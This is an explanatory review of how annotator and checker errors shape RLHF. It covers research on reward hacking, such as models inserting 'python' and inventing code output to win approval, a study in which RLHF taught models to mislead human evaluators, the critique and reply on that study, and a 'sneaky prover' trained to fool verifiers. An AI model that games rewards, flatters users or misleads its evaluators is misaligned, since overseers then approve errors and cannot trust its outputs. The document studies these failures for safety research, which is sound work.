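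Participants interpreted the same goal very differently. When they judged whether an office party invitation was inclusive, some required it to mention many cultures' holidays, and others required it to mention none. One checked whether the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget. A grader could agree perfectly with any one of these people and still apply a standard that their colleagues reject.

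Participants also tended to make their criteria too specific. A rule such as "mentions the date and price of the dress" worked for summaries of one news article but was useless for the next. Trying many versions on a few examples makes this more likely. If a user has four outputs that should each get a yes or a no, a criterion that produces random verdicts has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If the user tries ten such criteria, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 48%.

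EvalAssist also let people reach agreement with the AI grader by switching to another model or changing their own expected verdicts. Sometimes they had good reason to change their verdicts. One participant said that the AI had applied their criterion more accurately than they had and revealed gaps in their quick assessment. But the study had no separate ground truth, so we can't tell how often people corrected a mistake and how often they just deferred to the grader. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing users a more varied sample of outputs while they write their criteria. Testing the finished criterion on outputs that the user has judged but didn't use to write it would also show whether it works on new examples.

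## What happens when human judgments are used to train the model

RLHF pushes a model towards what its annotators prefer, so an interface that leads them to approve wrong answers also makes the model more likely to produce such answers. If the developer then collects more ratings, annotators judge the new model's answers, which contain more of what they approved before.

Training a model on human judgments amplifies some rating errors, while others do little harm. The effect depends heavily on whether annotators make mistakes independently or tend to make the same ones.

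### Random and shared errors

Suppose annotators compare a correct answer with a wrong one. They are often tired or careless, so each picks the correct answer only 61.6% of the time, but their mistakes are unrelated to how the answers are written. The more ratings the developer collects, the more likely the majority is to be right. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 61.6% preference gives the correct answer a lead of 0.47 points. More careful annotators would increase that lead, but random errors alone don't put the wrong answer ahead.

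Now suppose the wrong answer is fluent, the correct one is clumsy, and each annotator has a 70% chance of preferring the wrong one. A single rating has a 30% chance of being right, but the majority of 23 ratings has about a 2% chance. The reward model scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher, and extra ratings only make that result more certain.

If fluency misleads annotators on many questions, the reward model will also give higher scores to fluent answers on new questions, whether or not they are right. During training, the language model produces many answers and the highest-scoring ones become more common, so a mistake that was rare in the original ratings can affect a large share of the outputs.

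### What a more accurate rating saves

If errors are independent, the number of ratings needed to identify the better answer with a given certainty is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the accuracy of one rating. In the main DxHF experiment, accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary display and 66.3% with claims shown separately. The expression falls from 17.6 to 8.4, so the developer needs about half as many ratings. For a 95% chance that the majority is right, that means about 23 ratings instead of 48.

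Each comparison took 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Collecting 23 ratings with DxHF instead of 48 ordinary ones still saves time if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 17 seconds. If an ordinary comparison takes one minute, the total falls from 48 minutes to about 30.

The saving is very uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.03 implies that the 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly 0.5 to 9 percentage points. At the low end, the number of ratings the developer needs would fall by less than 10%, and the extra time would outweigh that saving unless a comparison normally took more than three minutes. Accuracy was also measured only as agreement with earlier crowd workers.

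This saving does not apply to shared errors. Suppose a new interface raised the chance that an annotator chooses correctly between the fluent and the clumsy answer from 30% to 45%. Most annotators would still choose the wrong answer, and the reward model would still score it higher, by 0.20 points instead of 0.85.

Similar arithmetic applies when annotators approve or reject one answer at a time. If each approval earns one point, and f and r are again the false acceptance and false rejection rates, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one on average by

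J = 1 − f − r

Gupta and Joshi (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of training with imperfect automatic checkers. They explain that if errors are independent, the strength of the training signal is proportional to J. In theory, a model learns when J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Ana and Ben were both 80% accurate, but their J values were 0.675 and 0.075, so Ana's approvals would provide a signal nine times as strong as Ben's.

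The same formula shows how an interface could weaken training. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the calculated error rates give a J of about 0.65 for people who saw the full article or three paragraphs from it, and 0.38 for those who saw an AI explanation. Training on approvals from the explanation group could turn out worse than 0.38 suggests, because people who read the same persuasive explanation are likely to make the same mistakes.

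### How a model exploits a flaw

Researchers can easily control which errors a checking program makes, which is hard to do with people. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a program that was always right and added one kind of error at a time.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
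|---|---|
| Approves wrong answers or rejects correct ones at random | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in a certain format | Rises more slowly while the model learns to avoid the format |
| Approves wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

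With "Certainly", the model mostly put the word in front of correct working. With "python", it began to write code and then made up the output. In one example, it answered −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted the outcome. Training could collapse even when the checker initially approved very few wrong answers, because the model learned to produce the kind of answer that the checker wrongly approved. Similarly, a developer who tested an interface only on the current model's outputs could miss a weakness that the model would learn to exploit during training.

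Random errors can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and one model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

Human errors are also systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings collected for RLHF and found that annotators were inconsistent in systematic ways. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs, and that training on their preferences sometimes sacrifices truth for agreement. It also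 notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

### Training that made errors harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's answers. It distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment, used because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much. A model can improve on the human and training rewards without improving on the oracle reward.

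In one task, the model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY test by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers.

The other task was to write programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Programmers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average.

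Wen and colleagues then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five people judged the answers to the questions, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
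|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| All judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. People putting in less effort can't explain the rise, because they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

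The false acceptance rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each column. If each output received one independent judgment, the 95% interval would run from about 11 to 38 points for the 24.1-point rise and from about 5 to 32 points for the 18.3-point rise. The sizes of the rises are therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain rises in all three cases.

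The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented or selected more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of them passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, yet evaluators spotted its error more easily.

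For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on the oracle reward. Those models became more accurate, and people's false acceptance rate rose much less. This supports the idea that the flawed training reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### Missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this study and found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. They dispute whether the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF, which uses annotators' feedback.

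The human evaluators could read the passage, but the reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. The reward models could therefore score an argument on how convincing it sounded, but not on whether it matched the text.

The code cut the passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although the language model could handle 4,096, so the model saw only the beginning. GPT-4o judged this shortened text too short to settle the answer for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. With so little information, its best strategy was to guess and argue persuasively for its guess.

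The programming task had similar but milder problems. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. The critics doubt that these problems explain most of the effect on programs, but they didn't rerun that task.

In a rerun of the question task with the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original study. The rerun differed in three ways. Both the language model and the reward model received the full passage. Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, replaced Llama 2. The language model also reasoned before answering, and the reward model received more detailed instructions.

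A further run kept the newer model and the new instructions, but passages were again missing or shortened. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the passage mattered. The critics define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the training reward rises, and this no longer happened. The reward hacking disappeared while the text was still missing, which contradicts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for it.

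Their definition of reward hacking also excludes a model that becomes more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Such a model could still lead people to accept more errors, which is what the original study measured. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would approve more or fewer of the corrected model's wrong answers. They had limited computing resources, and each run took eight specialised processors about three days.

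### The reply

The original researchers replied in the online version of the critique that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate flawed human supervision. Annotators with little time can't check every claim against a long article, so a reward model without access to the article represents their situation. They argued that cutting long inputs short is common in popular training software, even if the largest AI companies can avoid it. They also pointed out that they had never told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

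The critics found this unconvincing, partly because the paper doesn't discuss either choice. An appendix leaves the passage out of its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, so readers could easily have taken the list for shorthand. The critics add that judges in the earlier studies cited as precedents had other help, such as debates between models or software that confirmed quotations.

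The disagreement is partly about what the experiment was meant to represent. The reply calls it a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers give a particular fault in order to study it. The paper had presented it as a "standard RLHF pipeline". In the online discussion that followed, one reader objected that later papers had cited the study as a natural example of misalignment, when it showed only what badly implemented RLHF might do.

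The question-answering results are best read as evidence about training with a judge who can't see the source. In that situation, people accepted many more of the model's errors after training. The results are much weaker evidence about judges who can see the source. The programming result has held up better, because a reward based on two easy tests resembles what the programmers did. The reward's scores correlated with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59 compared with 0.63). But the result comes from ten evaluators, and nobody has repeated it with the full problem descriptions.

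### Training a model to be easier to check

If training can make errors harder to catch, it might also make them easier to catch. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. By legibility they mean how easily a person can tell whether a solution is correct. Their method builds on a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues and has three roles:

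- The helpful prover writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The sneaky prover writes wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The verifier is a smaller model that tries to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

One language model plays both provers, depending on its instructions. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on correct and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, then train the provers against it. A solution that the verifier scores below average receives a fixed penalty. One that scores above average receives its score as a reward if it fits the prover's role, or as a penalty if it doesn't. The sneaky prover's most convincing wrong solutions become training examples for the next verifier, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a verifier that is harder to fool can still recognise as correct.

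Ideally, the helpful prover would produce only correct solutions and the verifier would accept them all, while no prover of the same type could convince the verifier to accept a wrong one. Computer scientists call these two conditions completeness and soundness. Real models only approach them. The method worked best when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. A much weaker verifier made the training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to check.

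To measure the effect on people, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, and contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, more of its solutions were correct than the original model's, and they were about as easy to check, though not clearly easier.

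Contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that tricks that fool a small verifier can fool people too. The researchers describe the pilot study behind this result as potentially flawed. If the result holds, the procedure that produces a more checkable model also produces one that is good at misleading people.

Checkable solutions came at a cost in accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". Wrong answers would therefore double from 20% to 40%. Suppose someone discards every solution they reject. With the more checkable model, they would have to catch a much larger share of the errors to end up with about equally reliable answers:

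| | Trained for correctness | Trained for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions per 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Hypothetical false acceptance rate | 50% | 20% |
| Hypothetical false rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong solutions approved | 10 | 8 |
| Correct solutions approved | 72 | 54 |

In this example, the second model lets through two fewer errors but provides 18 fewer usable solutions. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for drug doses but hardly for homework.

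The method also needs problems with known answers, because the researchers have to tell the verifier which solutions were correct. This makes it hard to apply to advice or policy, where people most need help with checking.

### Later versions

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses two models to try to avoid the loss of accuracy that can come from training a model to write solutions that are easy to check. A solver is trained only to get the right answer. A translator rewrites the solution to be easier to check, without changing the answer. The translator gets less reward for sounding convincing when the solver is wrong, which should stop it from making bad answers look good.

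The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9% right. A model trained with a version of the older method got only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that it couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They didn't test whether people could check the translations more easily.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes two agents that search for evidence, one helpful and one sneaky. In the theoretical solution, the helpful agent supplies the easiest evidence that is sufficient to answer a question, while the sneaky one supplies the hardest, to make the model reading it wrongly decline to answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) discusses self-proving models, a 2024 method in which a fixed checking procedure questions the model about each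 answer when someone uses it. The paper itself considers the harder case where the checker is a person who may make mistakes.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to make models' reasoning legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much the written reasoning of 12 models helped weaker models. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% of answers right but ranked 11th for helpfulness. Once the researchers controlled for accuracy, reward models' scores had almost no correlation with legibility (−0.08). The study didn't test human readers, so the 45-second checks from 2024 remain the main evidence that training against a small verifier helps people.

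### From an interface to a trained model

No published study appears to have changed what annotators see, trained a language model on the resulting ratings, and then tested whether the model behaved better. DxHF collected ratings but didn't train a model on them. Kompatscher and colleagues trained models on people's feedback from two interfaces, but those models controlled simulated robots, and the difference in reward wasn't statistically significant.

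*RLHS* (2025) comes closest for language models, although it changed the timing of feedback instead of the display. In ordinary RLHF, a rater might approve a shopping assistant's advice before finding out whether the product has the feature they wanted. *RLHS* uses feedback given after a simulation has shown the consequences. In a test with 200 people, the ordinary RLHF model got slightly higher satisfaction ratings at first. After people saw how their choices had turned out, they rated the RLHS model significantly higher, and it also served their actual interests better. The training used AI feedback, which the researchers compared with human feedback in a separate study.

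The rerun by Chandna and colleagues is another hint. With the newer model and instructions in both runs, accuracy reached 72% when the passage was available and stayed near 50% when it wasn't. But the judge was a reward model instead of a person, and the language model also gained access to the passage, so we can't attribute the improvement to the judge alone.

In a direct test, two groups of annotators would rate the same answers using different interfaces. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each set of ratings, then ask new evaluators to judge both models' outputs against a ground truth. Comparing the accuracy of the two sets of ratings would take much less work, but it couldn't replace training the models, because an interface might remove many random errors and still leave the one error that annotators share and a model learns to exploit.
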